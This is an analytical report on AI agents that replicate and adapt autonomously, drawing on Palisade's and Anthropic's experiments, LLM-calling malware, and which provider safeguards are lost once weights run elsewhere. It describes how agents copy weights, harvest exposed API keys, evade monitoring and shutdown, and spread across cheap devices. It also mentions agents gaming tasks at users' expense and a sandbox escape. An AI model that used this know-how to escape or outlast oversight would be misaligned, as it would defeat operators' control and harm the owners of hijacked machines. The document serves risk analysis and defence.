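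Some agents made the opposite mistake and did not notice that they had succeeded. In another run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up a stable new service, saw that the original was still shrinking, and set up an unnecessary second one. Gemini 2.5 Flash created more than three instances in 80% of its runs. Excess copies waste resources, and for a rogue agent they would also attract attention.

The experiment is weaker evidence of replication in the full sense. A new instance in the same cluster counted as a success, although the paper's definition refers to other machines or clusters. The agents had permission to manage the service, and keeping it running was their job. The cluster's software also did most of the copying. None of this affects the comparison between the two columns, because every model had the same help.

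### The combinations

An agent can have any one of the three abilities without the others. An agent adapts when it continues to function after its environment changes or a plan fails. For example, if the joinery firm's bank redesigns its website, the bookkeeping agent adapts by working out where the statements have gone. An agent improves itself when it raises its own capability, or a successor's, above the starting level. The bookkeeping agent would do this if it trained a better model for reading handwritten invoices and started using it.

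| Copies itself | Adapts | Improves | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | A simple worm that repeats one fixed routine |
| No | Yes | No | One long-lived agent that keeps finding new ways to pay its bills |
| No | No | Yes | AI research under supervision, in which a model helps to build a better one |
| Yes | Yes | No | An agent that spreads and changes tactics but never becomes more capable |
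| Yes | No | Yes | A population of von Neumann's machines, in which offspring inherit a lucky change |
| No | Yes | Yes | One agent that rewrites its own instructions as it learns |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | ARA as Kinniment and colleagues defined it |

A simple worm can reach thousands of machines in a day, but all its copies depend on the same weakness, so fixing that weakness everywhere stops it. A long-lived agent that adapts but does not copy itself may get past every obstacle it meets and still disappear when somebody switches off its only server. The July 2026 agents were closer to this second kind. They kept finding new ways around barriers, but OpenAI had started them, and their weights stayed on its computers.

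An AI system doing supervised AI research doesn't need to be able to copy itself or survive on its own, because the laboratory supplies the hardware, pays the bills and handles most problems. People can stop it at any time, but it may produce a system that is harder to stop, and the usual precautions against a spreading program would not prevent that. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* accordingly treats uncontrolled AI research and self-replication as separate risks, and OpenAI also puts self-improvement in its own category.

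The Shanghai researchers also studied agents that changed themselves without copying themselves. They let agents built on OpenClaw, the software behind MJ Rathbun, read posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Some of the agents then edited the file that held their core instructions. The researchers gave a file edited by an agent running MiniMax-M2.1 to agents running four models and exposed them to 30 attacks that hid instructions in web pages. Agents running the weakest model, Qwen3-32B, fell for 16 of the attacks with the original file and 10 with the edited one. Agents running the other three models fell for one to three fewer attacks with the edited file.

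This is a small case of self-improvement for the model that wrote the file, while the other three benefited from another model's notes. The improvement may also have depended on what the agents had been reading, because safety and hacking were unusually popular subjects on Moltbook. In the same laboratory's other tests, agents that built up a memory of past jobs often learned shortcuts that raised their scores at the expense of the people they were working for. An agent that can rewrite itself may become more capable, less reliable, or both.

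The line between adapting and improving is not always clear. Wijk expected an agent to overcome some obstacles through research and by improving itself. One of his borderline tasks is to train a small image-recognition model, which an agent that cannot process images might need in order to use certain websites. Training that model would count as both adaptation and self-improvement. The distinction is still useful in clear cases, because an agent can survive for a long time by being resourceful, without becoming more capable.

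### When copies multiply

Wijk's assumption that a few copies could become many holds only under a certain condition, which a simple model makes explicit. What follows is an illustration and not a forecast. Suppose that each copy makes *a* attempts to create another before somebody removes it, and that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. On average, a copy then leaves *a* × *p* successors. If there are *N* copies in one generation, the expected number in the next is

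*N* × *a* × *p*.

The population grows, on average, only if *a* × *p* is greater than 1. If it is below 1, each generation is smaller than the last, and the population dies out however many copies it started with. Epidemiologists use the same rule for a disease, which spreads only if each patient infects more than one other person.

The table applies the rule to three success rates. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reported the first two as the ends of the range for one open-weight model in Palisade Research's experiment. The third is hypothetical. The last column assumes 100 initial copies that make 20 attempts each.

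| Success rate *p* | Attempts needed for growth | Expected copies after five generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | More than 5 | About 79,000 |
| 0.06 | More than 16 | About 250 |
| 0.02 | More than 50 | About 1 |

A modest difference in how often agents succeed at copying themselves separates a growing population from one that is nearly extinct. An agent that fails 94% of the time would still multiply if each copy made 20 attempts, because each would produce 1.2 new copies on average. A developer who saw only the failure rate in a list of test results might be reassured.

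Defenders can reduce *p* by repairing the weaknesses that copies exploit or by making it harder to rent a server anonymously, and they can reduce *a* by finding and removing copies sooner. In RepliBench, the domains of obtaining the weights, obtaining computing power and installing a copy affect *p*, while the persistence domain affects *a*. A high value of one can make up for a low value of the other. An agent that succeeds only once in 50 attempts needs to survive long enough to make more than 50, which it might do on a server that nobody checks.

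Adaptation matters because the success rate, *p*, changes over time. Suppose *p* starts at 0.19, each copy makes 20 attempts, and defenders learn enough from every generation to cut *p* by a fifth. Each copy initially leaves an average of 3.8 successors. By the seventh generation of attempts, this average has fallen just below 1, and the expected population has peaked at 106 copies. After 13 generations, the expected population is less than one. A simple worm would follow roughly this course because it cannot find another way in after defenders fix the vulnerability it exploits.

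If the agent instead finds new approaches as quickly as defenders block the old ones, *p* stays at 0.19, and the expected number after the same 13 generations is about 34 million. No real population would grow that fast for long, because it would run out of suitable machines or money. Both cases start from the same agent with the same success rate, so a test of copying on the first day would give the same result in each.

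Imperfect adaptation can make this difference, because the agent only has to keep *p* above 1/*a*, which is 0.05 for a copy that makes 20 attempts. It could lose nearly three quarters of its original success rate and continue to grow. It doesn't have to improve itself either, if its existing abilities are enough to find the next approach. Self-improvement would matter more if defenders became more capable, for example by using better AI systems, and the agent had to keep up.

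The model leaves out chance, which works against small populations. With *p* at 0.19 and ten attempts per copy, the average copy leaves 1.9 successors, so the population should nearly double each generation. But if each attempt succeeds or fails independently, a single starting copy still has almost a one in five chance that its whole line will die out, usually because the first few copies are unlucky. Shutting down a copy therefore matters much more early on, when removing one of three may end the outbreak, than later, when removing one of 30,000 has almost no effect.

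Attempts by identical copies are not fully independent, either. The copies run on the same weights and are likely to make the same mistakes, so a defence that stops one may stop them all. A constant *p* does not capture this, because an average of 0.19 could describe an agent that always succeeds against about a fifth of machines and never succeeds against the rest. Such an agent would spread quickly through the machines it could enter and then stop, unless it found a way into the others.

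## Agents that hold their own weights and agents that depend on a provider

How easily an agent multiplies and how long each copy survives depend heavily on whether the copy has to take a model with it. An API-dependent agent uses a model hosted by a provider, which it reaches over the internet through an account or key. A weight-holding agent runs on a copy of the weights outside the developer's systems. The joinery firm's bookkeeping agent is API-dependent. It would become weight-holding if the firm ran it with an open-weight model on a workshop computer, though its job would be the same.

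### What has to move

*Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from early 2026, considers agents built on OpenClaw, the software behind MJ Rathbun. Anyone can download OpenClaw, so a copy needs only the files that distinguish the original agent from others, which are a few text files totaling about 50 KB. The agent's notes and history add to this, but the essay estimates that the whole package would be no more than about a millionth of the size of a large model's weights.

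The size of a model's weights is roughly the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the model) times the space each one takes up. A model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, fills 1,000 GB. The larger model in Palisade Research's experiment, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, has 122 billion parameters and fills about 119 GB, or roughly one byte per parameter. A slow home connection that uploads 10 megabits a second would take less than a second to send 1 MB of text files and more than 26 hours to send the 119 GB.

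Data centres have much faster connections, and Air and colleagues report that Palisade's agents took 30 to 60 minutes to make each copy. The transfer is still conspicuous, as Jamieson O'Reilly points out in Futurism, because it sends 100 GB through a company's network after every break-in.

An agent that runs on published weights can avoid part of this problem. In a minority of Palisade's successful runs, the agent found the model on Hugging Face and downloaded it onto the new machine instead of sending its own copy. Nobody had suggested this. The download is just as large, but machine-learning companies make similar ones all the time. But the agent depends on the download site until the transfer is complete.

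Evaluators can use RepliBench for either kind of agent. Black and colleagues score the theft of weights separately, so an evaluator can ignore that score when assessing an agent that only needs an API.

### Hardware, money and ability

An API-dependent agent can run on almost any server, because the provider does the heavy computing. *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that some hosting companies offer small servers free, and that a user may already have given the agent a card number. But the agent also has to pay for every request to the model, or get somebody else to pay. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* reports Anthropic's suggestion that an agent could steal people's credentials and use their accounts with commercial providers.

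A weight-holding agent needs enough memory and processing power to run the model itself. Palisade ran its larger model on two H100s, which are Nvidia data-centre processors, rented for $5 to $8 an hour. Two smaller models each ran on a single A100, an older processor, for $1 to $2 an hour. Renting continuously for a year would cost about $9,000 to $18,000 for a copy of a smaller model and $44,000 to $70,000 for the larger one. Air and colleagues argue that the smaller models would also fit on a powerful consumer graphics card, though they tested only on data-centre hardware.

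The most capable open-weight models need far more hardware. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports a security analyst's warning that criminals can download GLM-5.2 and run it themselves instead of buying stolen API keys. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than 1,000 GB. Just holding the weights at that size would take at least 13 H100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. A criminal group could rent that many GPUs, but an agent would seldom find them on a machine it broke into.

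An API-dependent agent can use a much stronger model than it could run itself. It may also become more capable when the provider releases a new model, without doing any research itself. An agent that holds its own weights stays at the level of those weights until it gets better ones and the hardware to run them.

*Personality Self-Replicators* predicts that API-dependent agents will spread sooner than weight-holding ones but do less harm, perhaps about as much as computer viruses do. It argues that a model able to copy its own weights would have to be so advanced that a takeover would be a real risk. That argument is plausible for a closed model, which would have to defeat its developer's security. Palisade's results are evidence against it for open-weight models, since some fairly small ones copied their own weights in a simplified test.

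### Who can see it and who can end it

The provider receives every prompt an API-dependent agent sends and produces every reply. This visibility has already helped expose human attackers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company identified and disrupted. In September, Anthropic (2026) reported that AI had automated much of another operation, including the phishing. The company considers that operation consistent with Russian state espionage.

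A provider can have records of an incident without noticing it. After the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, the company found transcripts that the search had missed and discovered a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. To stop an agent in time, a provider would need to search much faster.

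According to *Personality Self-Replicators*, an API-dependent agent would look to the company hosting its server like any other web application that calls a language model, unless the agent did something obviously harmful.

No provider monitors an agent that holds its own weights. The owners of the machines and networks it uses may notice large transfers, unexpected use of graphics processors or unusual traffic between devices. They can shut down the copies they find, but each owner controls only some of the machines. In contrast, agents that depend on an API could run on thousands of servers and still lose access to their model within a minute if they all used the same account and the provider closed it.

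| | API-dependent agent | Weight-holding agent |
|---|---|---|
| What a new copy needs | Scaffold, prompt, memory files and a working key | Scaffold, prompt, memory files and the weights |
| Typical size | Well under 1 MB for the files that make the agent distinctive | From several GB to more than 1,000 GB |
| Hardware | A small server | One or more powerful processors, or many weak devices working together |
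| Money | Server rent and a charge for each request | Rent for expensive hardware, or access to somebody else's |
| Who can see its reasoning | The model provider | Whoever controls the machine, if they look |
| Who can end it | The provider, for every copy on an account; the host, for each server | The owner or host of each machine |
| Ability | That of the best model it can get access to | That of the best model its hardware can run |

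### Malware that calls a hosted model

Some malicious software already sends requests to a language model while it runs. It depends on a provider in the same way as a rogue agent that doesn't hold its own weights, although none of the known examples is a rogue agent, because each performs a narrow job for a human operator. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported in November that attackers had begun using such software in active operations.

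iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* describes two of Google's cases. PROMPTFLUX asks Google's Gemini model to rewrite its code every hour so that security software won't recognise it. Google considered it experimental and reported that it could not yet compromise a victim's device or network. PROMPTSTEAL was further along. APT28, a group backed by the Russian government, used it against Ukrainian targets. It asks a Qwen model for the commands it needs to collect documents, and reaches the model through Hugging Face's API.

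PROMPTSTEAL's operators chose an open-weight model but still relied on a provider to run it. The model has 32 billion parameters, which at two bytes each would take 64 GB, far too much for most office computers. Calling the model remotely kept the malware small but gave an outside company a record of the malware's requests and the power to refuse them.

Investigators can also use the key to find malware. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, searched a year of files on VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files, for API keys and model prompts. SentinelOne's *LABScon25 Replay* reports more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. By searching for prompts as well, the researchers found MalTerminal, which uses GPT-4 to generate ransomware and may be the earliest known malware of this kind. The Hacker News (2025) reports no evidence that anyone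 used it in an attack, and it may have been only a demonstration.

Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* explains that built-in keys make LLM-enabled malware powerful but fragile, because the malware loses the model if the provider cancels them. An agent that could find another key would be less fragile. Most of the 7,000 files found in the search for keys were not malicious and came from people who had leaked their keys by accident. The search therefore shows both how defenders can find keys and how many are exposed for an agent to use. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents found working Hugging Face credentials in much the same way.

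Malware can also run without a provider. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, describes a prototype that used a language model already installed on the victim's computer. It worked with some help from its creator, but only on powerful workstations and a new class of PCs with AI hardware. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a later prototype, from researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere, that runs its model on the graphics processors of the machines it infects. Cancelling a key cannot stop this prototype, but its makers, like PROMPTSTEAL's operators, need victims with suitable hardware.

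### Palisade's experiment

In an experiment published in May 2026, Palisade Research tested both open-weight and hosted models. To succeed, an agent had to break into another machine and set up a model there that answered requests. The open-weight models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT had no access to theirs, so Palisade gave them the weights and scaffold of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B to install.

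| Model in control | Model it installed | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Itself | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Itself | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 33% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 6% | 6% |
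| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0% | 0% |

Air and colleagues exclude refusals because they want to measure ability. That is reasonable for open-weight models, since anyone can train the refusals out of them. For hosted models, the last column better indicates what would happen if someone simply asked. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, but its refusals depended partly on how Palisade described the task, so a persistent user could probably get a rate higher than 15%.

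Hosted models improved quickly. Claude went from 6% to 81% in the nine months between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6. The samples are small, with 36 runs without a refusal for each model, but chance could not plausibly explain such a large difference.

Palisade also tested whether the copies could replicate themselves. Replicas of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9% of attempts against a second target and 6% against a third, again excluding refusals. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a rented machine in Canada and spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India, one after another. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no human intervened after the first prompt. The last copy was still working when the researchers ended the test.

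Each of Palisade's deliberately weak targets had one easy flaw, none of the defences a company would normally have, and login details stored where the agent could reach them. O'Reilly compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and thought even moderate monitoring would make the results look much less alarming. Palisade also told the agents which machine to attack and made sure that machine had the necessary processors. Air and colleagues acknowledge that finding vulnerable machines with enough computing power is probably the main obstacle outside a laboratory. They did not test whether agents could do this, whether copies would survive attempts to remove them, or whether a model would try to spread without instructions.

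They argue that copies could spread faster than people respond, because each copy takes under an hour and companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. The comparison is a little unfair because the 10-day figure covers intrusions of every kind, and most intruders don't install more than 100 GB of files and run a graphics processor at full power.

### Did Claude copy itself?

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate in Palisade's experiment, but it didn't replicate itself. By Air and colleagues' own definition, an agent replicates only if it copies its prompt, weights and scaffold, and Claude installed another model's weights with another scaffold. In von Neumann's terms, Claude was a constructor that built a different machine from a description it was given.

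If Claude installs Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on a new machine, the agent that attacks the next machine has Qwen's abilities. Claude's 81% success rate therefore applies only to the first step, and growth afterwards depends on Qwen's rate, which was 19% at best. The comparison is approximate because Claude and Qwen used different scaffolds, but a strong model that spreads this way would still start a population much weaker than itself.

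A hosted model could replicate in another sense, by copying its scaffold and prompt instead of its weights. Claude could have copied these to the new machine, along with a key that let the copy call Claude. The copy would have been as capable as the original until somebody cancelled the key, and its files would have been far smaller than a set of model weights. Palisade didn't test this kind of replication, which *Personality Self-Replicators* describes as the most likely. In the essay's harmless example, an owner tells an agent to copy itself to a rented server and wakes up to find two agents with the same personality.

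### Anthropic's television boxes

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published a study of whether agents could spread using cheap consumer devices instead of data centres. Anthropic tested the necessary abilities separately, with different models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*.

The first test was whether a small model could prepare unfamiliar hardware to run a language model. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on eight of nine types of hardware, from small hobbyist boards to servers. It set up Llama 3.1 8B rather than a copy of itself, according to 24tv.ua's *На этот раз дело серьезно*.

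Anthropic then tested whether cheap devices could share the work of running a larger model. It connected 15 unbranded Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each, and ran Gemma4-26B-A4B across them. Together they produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that speed, a 500-token reply would take over 20 minutes, and an agent may need hundreds of replies to finish a job.

The test closest to replication used eight simulated Android devices with an interface deliberately left open. An agent running on GLM-5.2 spread to all eight devices in four of five trials and to seven in the other. The devices were far too small to run GLM-5.2, so it ran on a separate server throughout, and the agent installed Llama 3.1 8B on each device it reached. No other open-weight model in the test could complete the sequence by itself.

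So the model that did the copying was again different from the model it installed. The agent in this test was also closer to an API-dependent agent than to the weight-holding kind Anthropic warned about. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) quotes the company saying such a replicator would have "no centralized point to shut off". The test did have a central point, the server that ran GLM-5.2.

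Anthropic did not claim to have built a complete worm, but it projected that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could become capable enough by the end of 2026 if they continued to improve at their past rate. Even then, setting up the model on the hardware in the study would take 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours for Gemma4-26B-A4B. volny.centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports Anthropic's estimate that a network of hijacked devices as large as Kimwolf, a real one that exploited similar boxes, could hold about 133,000 copies of a model. Their combined output would be no more than that of about 40 H100s. Each copy would have the equivalent of roughly 1/3,000 of one processor, whereas Palisade gave its larger model two processors.

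In Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*, Ciaran Martin, Britain's former cybersecurity chief, says that running a small model on cheap televisions is not a security crisis, and he finds "vendor exaggeration" in an otherwise interesting technical paper. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, is more worried that a worm could improvise ways to hijack devices and leave defenders with no single place to shut it down.

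The experiments showed that a large model can install a small one and that cheap devices can run a model very slowly. Martin is right that they did not show a small model spreading by itself. His objection to the forecast is weaker, since Palisade's results suggest how quickly models can improve at this kind of task. But a more capable small model would still be limited by the speed of a television box. A population like this would be hard to remove completely but, until the hardware improves, not very good at anything that requires much thought.

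### Agents that are partly both

An agent does not have to remain one kind permanently. It can change providers when one closes its account, or keep a small model on its own machine for when no provider will serve it. MJ Rathbun's operator changed providers by choice. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes the ability to switch as the main weakness of relying on providers to shut agents down, and predicts that it will matter more as more models become good enough to run an agent for long periods.

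Suppose the abandoned bookkeeping agent uses a hosted model to reconcile accounts and a small local model to send payment reminders. If the provider cancels the agent's API key, the agent can no longer match invoices to payments, but it keeps running and sending reminders. It might even do more harm than before, because it can no longer tell which invoices have been paid.

A hybrid agent could also run on a weak local model and ask a strong hosted one for advice. Anthropic tested this by letting Qwen3.5-9B consult Claude Opus 4.8, and found no marked improvement. Tom's Hardware reports that the smaller models couldn't make good use of a larger one's help. An agent may need considerable ability to recognise when it is stuck and ask a useful question. The result covers only a few models and one kind of task, but it suggests that access to a strong model isn't enough if a weak one makes the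 decisions.

### Weights, memory or goal

If an agent can replace its model, it isn't obvious what makes it the same agent afterwards. Its weights determine much of what it can do, but they don't distinguish it from other agents that run on the same model. If the joinery firm and a fraudster both downloaded Qwen3.6-27B, identifying agents by their weights would count their two agents as one.

Memory and instructions distinguish the two, and can also affect ability. When Anthropic let Qwen3.5-9B pass notes from one generation to the next, its success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%, with no change to its weights. Memory is less stable than weights, though, because an agent changes its files whenever it adds a note. *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that such agents could also split, or combine their files with another agent's, and still work. After enough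 changes, a descendant might have little in common with the original agent.

An agent's goal can persist even when everything else about the agent is replaced. In Palisade's demonstration across three continents, each copy passed the original prompt to the next, and a copy could have given the same prompt to a different model. But a shared goal does not by itself make one agent a copy of another, since two fraudsters who have never met may both tell their agents to send false invoices.

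Which of these matters depends on who is asking. A developer whose weights have leaked wants to find every copy, whatever the copies are doing. A provider looks for accounts and prompts that resemble those of an agent it has already banned. For people trying to stop an agent, the goal is probably the best guide. If an agent running on Claude installed Qwen on ten other machines and gave each one its instructions, Anthropic could stop the original by closing one account, but the ten Qwen agents would continue its work despite having different weights.

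## Which safeguards stop working once an agent runs elsewhere

A provider can filter, record or refuse an agent's requests only while the provider runs the agent's model. This limit is the basis of the 2023 argument that the ability to replicate marks a threshold in how dangerous a model is.

### The threshold argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. Most protections against a model's misuse or misbehaviour are deployment safeguards, which operate where a provider serves the model.
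2. An agent that runs its own copy of the model elsewhere is outside the reach of these safeguards.
3. The developer therefore can't limit the harm by choosing how to deploy the model. The only limit left is what the model is able to do.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of risk. Deployment risks come from people using a model, for example through an API. Containment risks come from "merely possessing" a powerful model, which might escape or be stolen. A filter on the API reduces only deployment risks. Anthropic therefore decided to base the need for stronger security on a model's underlying knowledge and abilities, even if safety training stopped the model from using them, because a thief could almost certainly remove that training for less than 1% of what the model had cost to train.

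Kinniment and colleagues based their version of the argument on scale, writing that it is "much harder to bound the risks" from a system that might have "years of runtime and thousands or millions of copies".

To bound a risk is to show that it can't exceed some level. A made-up calculation illustrates the difficulty. While an agent depends on a provider, the number of requests it can make to the model is at most

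accounts × requests per day × days before the ban.

With one account, a limit of 10,000 requests a day and a ban after three days, the total is 30,000. The provider sets the daily limit and can influence the other two numbers. For agents that hold their own weights, the total is

copies × requests per copy per day × days of operation.

A thousand copies, each making 10,000 requests a day, would make 7.3 billion requests in two years, and the developer would not control the number of copies, their pace, or how long they ran. An evaluator can observe what an agent achieves with 30,000 requests, but no test could do this for 7.3 billion.

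The calculation also suggests that the third step goes too far. At the rents Palisade Research paid for its larger model, 1,000 copies would cost $44 million to $70 million a year. The agents' income, or the number of machines they could take over, would limit how many copies could run. A developer can't measure these limits before releasing a model, so they are of little use as a guarantee.

### What holds in each case

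*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do with a model it hosts: monitor usage, limit its rate, detect unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer can do none of these with a copy that somebody has downloaded. The table below covers similar measures and some that the developer doesn't run. A safeguard "holds" if it works about as well against the agent as against an ordinary customer, "weakens" if it works less well but still has some effect, and is "lost" if it has no effect on the agent.

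| Safeguard | API-dependent agent | Agent on stolen weights | Agent on published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | Hold | Lost | Lost |
| Monitoring of prompts and replies | Holds | Lost | Lost |
| Rate limits | Hold | Lost: only the hardware limits speed | Lost: only the hardware limits speed |
| Account bans | Weaken: each ban covers one provider | Lost | Lost |
| Model updates and withdrawal | Hold | Lost | Weaken: websites can remove the download, but existing copies stay as they are |
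| Shutdown | Holds: the provider can cut off the model | Weakens: the owner or host of each machine has to act | Weakens: the owner or host of each machine has to act |
| Trained refusals | Hold | Weaken: whoever holds the weights can change them | Weaken: whoever holds the weights can change them |
| Cloud providers' customer checks | Weaken: a small server attracts little attention | Weaken: they cover only rented machines | Weaken: they cover only rented machines |
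| Law enforcement | Weakens: the provider has records, but there may be nobody to arrest | Weakens: the theft is a crime to investigate, but records are few | Weakens: records are few, and having the weights is usually legal |

The first column shows what a provider could do, but a provider may not do all of it. OpenAI, for example, had switched off its hacking filters before the July 2026 break-in. The provider also may not be the model's developer. The malware PROMPTSTEAL used a Qwen model through Hugging Face, so Hugging Face could have cut it off but Qwen's developer could not.

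Stolen and published weights differ mainly in how other people can respond. A developer whose weights have been stolen wants every copy destroyed and has legal grounds to demand this, whereas a developer that publishes its weights has deliberately let others keep copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can still remove a published model, which significantly hinders many casual malicious users. Removal would also hinder agents like the few in Palisade's experiment that downloaded a fresh copy of their model onto a new machine.

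### Safeguards inside the weights

Refusals are the only protection in the table that stays with the model when it is copied elsewhere, but they are fragile. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) states that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them sufficiently laborious. People have already modified thousands of open-weight text models to remove their safeguards. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an explanation from earlier research by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over what a model can already do, and that a little more training quickly restores the hidden ability.

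Refusals can also weaken by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that training a model on harmless data can have this effect. If the bookkeeping agent retrained its model to read handwritten invoices, the new version might refuse less often.

Refusals may work better against a rogue agent than against a criminal. A criminal can look for a model that has been modified not to refuse. An agent that nobody is helping would have to alter its own weights or choose different ones, and it might have no reason to. In Palisade's experiment, refusals cut the success rate of one open-weight model by more than half.

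O'Brien and colleagues propose filtering dangerous material out of the training data. This is a sturdier safeguard because the model never learns the material, so there is no hidden ability to bring back. Filtering suits specialised knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, but it is hard to see how it could prevent replication. Customers want models that can set up a server, fix broken software and pay a bill, and a model trained without these skills would work poorly as a bookkeeping agent. In November 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) called the technical means of reducing the risks of open-weight models immature.

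### Crossing the same line without replication

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses its deployment safeguards over every downloaded copy, even if no agent has copied anything. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight Frontier Models* (2026) describes access to models as a spectrum, from internal use only to full release. It puts the critical boundary at the point where the weights become public, because the developer then goes from having some operational control to having none.

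An API-dependent agent can also copy itself to 100 servers and still be subject to its provider's safeguards. Whether an agent gets beyond deployment safeguards therefore depends on who holds the weights, and replication is neither necessary nor sufficient.

However, replication lets an agent increase its number of copies without any further human decision. When people download a model, someone chooses to run each copy, pays for it and might stop if a customer complained or the police called. This difference supports a narrower version of the argument, in which the threshold marks the point where a population of agents can grow by itself, though the loss of safeguards may have come earlier.

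According to the November 2025 update, open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If a closed model became able to replicate, keeping its weights secure might delay the arrival of agents with that ability by only about a year, unless the developers of open-weight models accepted the same limit.

Tse and colleagues, by contrast, say there is "no substantial evidence" that publishing a model's weights makes the risk of loss of control worse than selling access does, so their framework leaves that risk out. The framework takes a set of protocols and applies them to open-weight models. These protocols often assume that the developer can restrict access, monitor use or reverse a release, and the framework identifies where each assumption fails.

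One of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes open-weight models and so has an interest in the answer. The incidents of 2026 still give it some support, because the agents behind the Hugging Face attack and the AISI incident all ran on closed models. Kimi K3's escape from a sandbox is a minor counterexample. A lack of evidence is also less reassuring for open-weight models than for closed ones because, as the framework warns, developers can't observe what happens to a model after they publish it.

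However this is settled, Tse and colleagues recommend that developers set lower capability thresholds for warnings on models they intend to publish, because they will have few ways to correct a mistake afterwards.

### Protection from people who have never seen the model

The threshold argument is made from the developer's point of view, which makes the loss of safeguards seem more complete than it is. Suppose the joinery firm's agent runs on published weights on a computer in the workshop, and everyone has forgotten about it. No AI company can stop it, but the bank can still refuse a payment, a supplier can still query a strange email, and the landlord can still cut off the electricity, all without knowing which model the agent uses.

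These protections are uneven. The bank sees only payments, and the landlord may not notice anything. The protections also work better against an agent that does something conspicuous in one place than against many copies that each do a little. But they set a limit on harm that doesn't depend on the model's ability. The third step of the argument leaves out this limit.

A population outside every safeguard may also be too weak to matter much. The network of hijacked television boxes that Anthropic projected would hold many copies but have little computing power. A single capable agent inside a company might do more damage than all of them if it had working passwords and a supervisor who had stopped reading its log. Every safeguard in the first column would be available against that agent, but someone would have to use one.

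### The debate over a point of no return

By 2024, some researchers feared that replication would be irreversible as well as hard to measure. Segerie (2024) wrote in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* that "we are approaching a point of no return" and called for a non-proliferation treaty. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, then at CeSIA, an AI safety centre in Paris, published the post on 31 May on the AI Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two linked websites where AI safety researchers debate, and it drew long replies.

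Segerie imagined that somebody publishes or leaks a model that can earn enough to keep itself running and adapt to avoid detection. Nobody could then recall the weights. Shutting down the internet would eventually starve cities, which depend on it for deliveries. Restarting every cloud provider's machines would miss the copies on private computers, and the agent could spread again from a single surviving copy.

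Segerie expected early versions to adapt badly and thought people could probably stop them. For an agent that could adapt fully, he put the chance of an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control at 60%. Copies that preserved themselves would outlast the others, and he expected this selection to push the survivors towards taking over.

This combines the claim that people could not remove every copy with the claim that whatever survived would end up in control. Anthropic had already separated the two in its 2023 policy, where it speculated about a future model that could avoid shutdown indefinitely but that people could still stop "with focused human intervention".

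The AI researcher Richard Ngo disputed the second claim. He argued that rogue agents would live on the fringes of society, constantly dodging attempts to remove them. To stay relevant, they would have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies with far less computing power. If they grew rich enough to buy more, they would attract police attention. Ngo agreed that the escape of a superintelligent system would be terrible. For systems closer to human ability, he worried more about the millions of other models, some perhaps misaligned, that people would deliberately deploy for sensitive work.

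Ngo added that researchers had introduced ARA mainly as a benchmark, something easy to measure that roughly tracks other dangers. He said that Paul Christiano, one of Kinniment's co-authors, regretted how much people had come to treat it as a threat in its own right.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, partly agreed. He didn't find ARA very compelling by itself, but considered it a reasonable threshold for putting a rough limit on danger, since a model that can't manage it probably can't do much direct harm unaided. Ngo agreed, but said this was true only because the bar was low. Buying computing power is much easier than expert-level hacking. On that view, reaching the threshold is weak evidence of how dangerous a model is.

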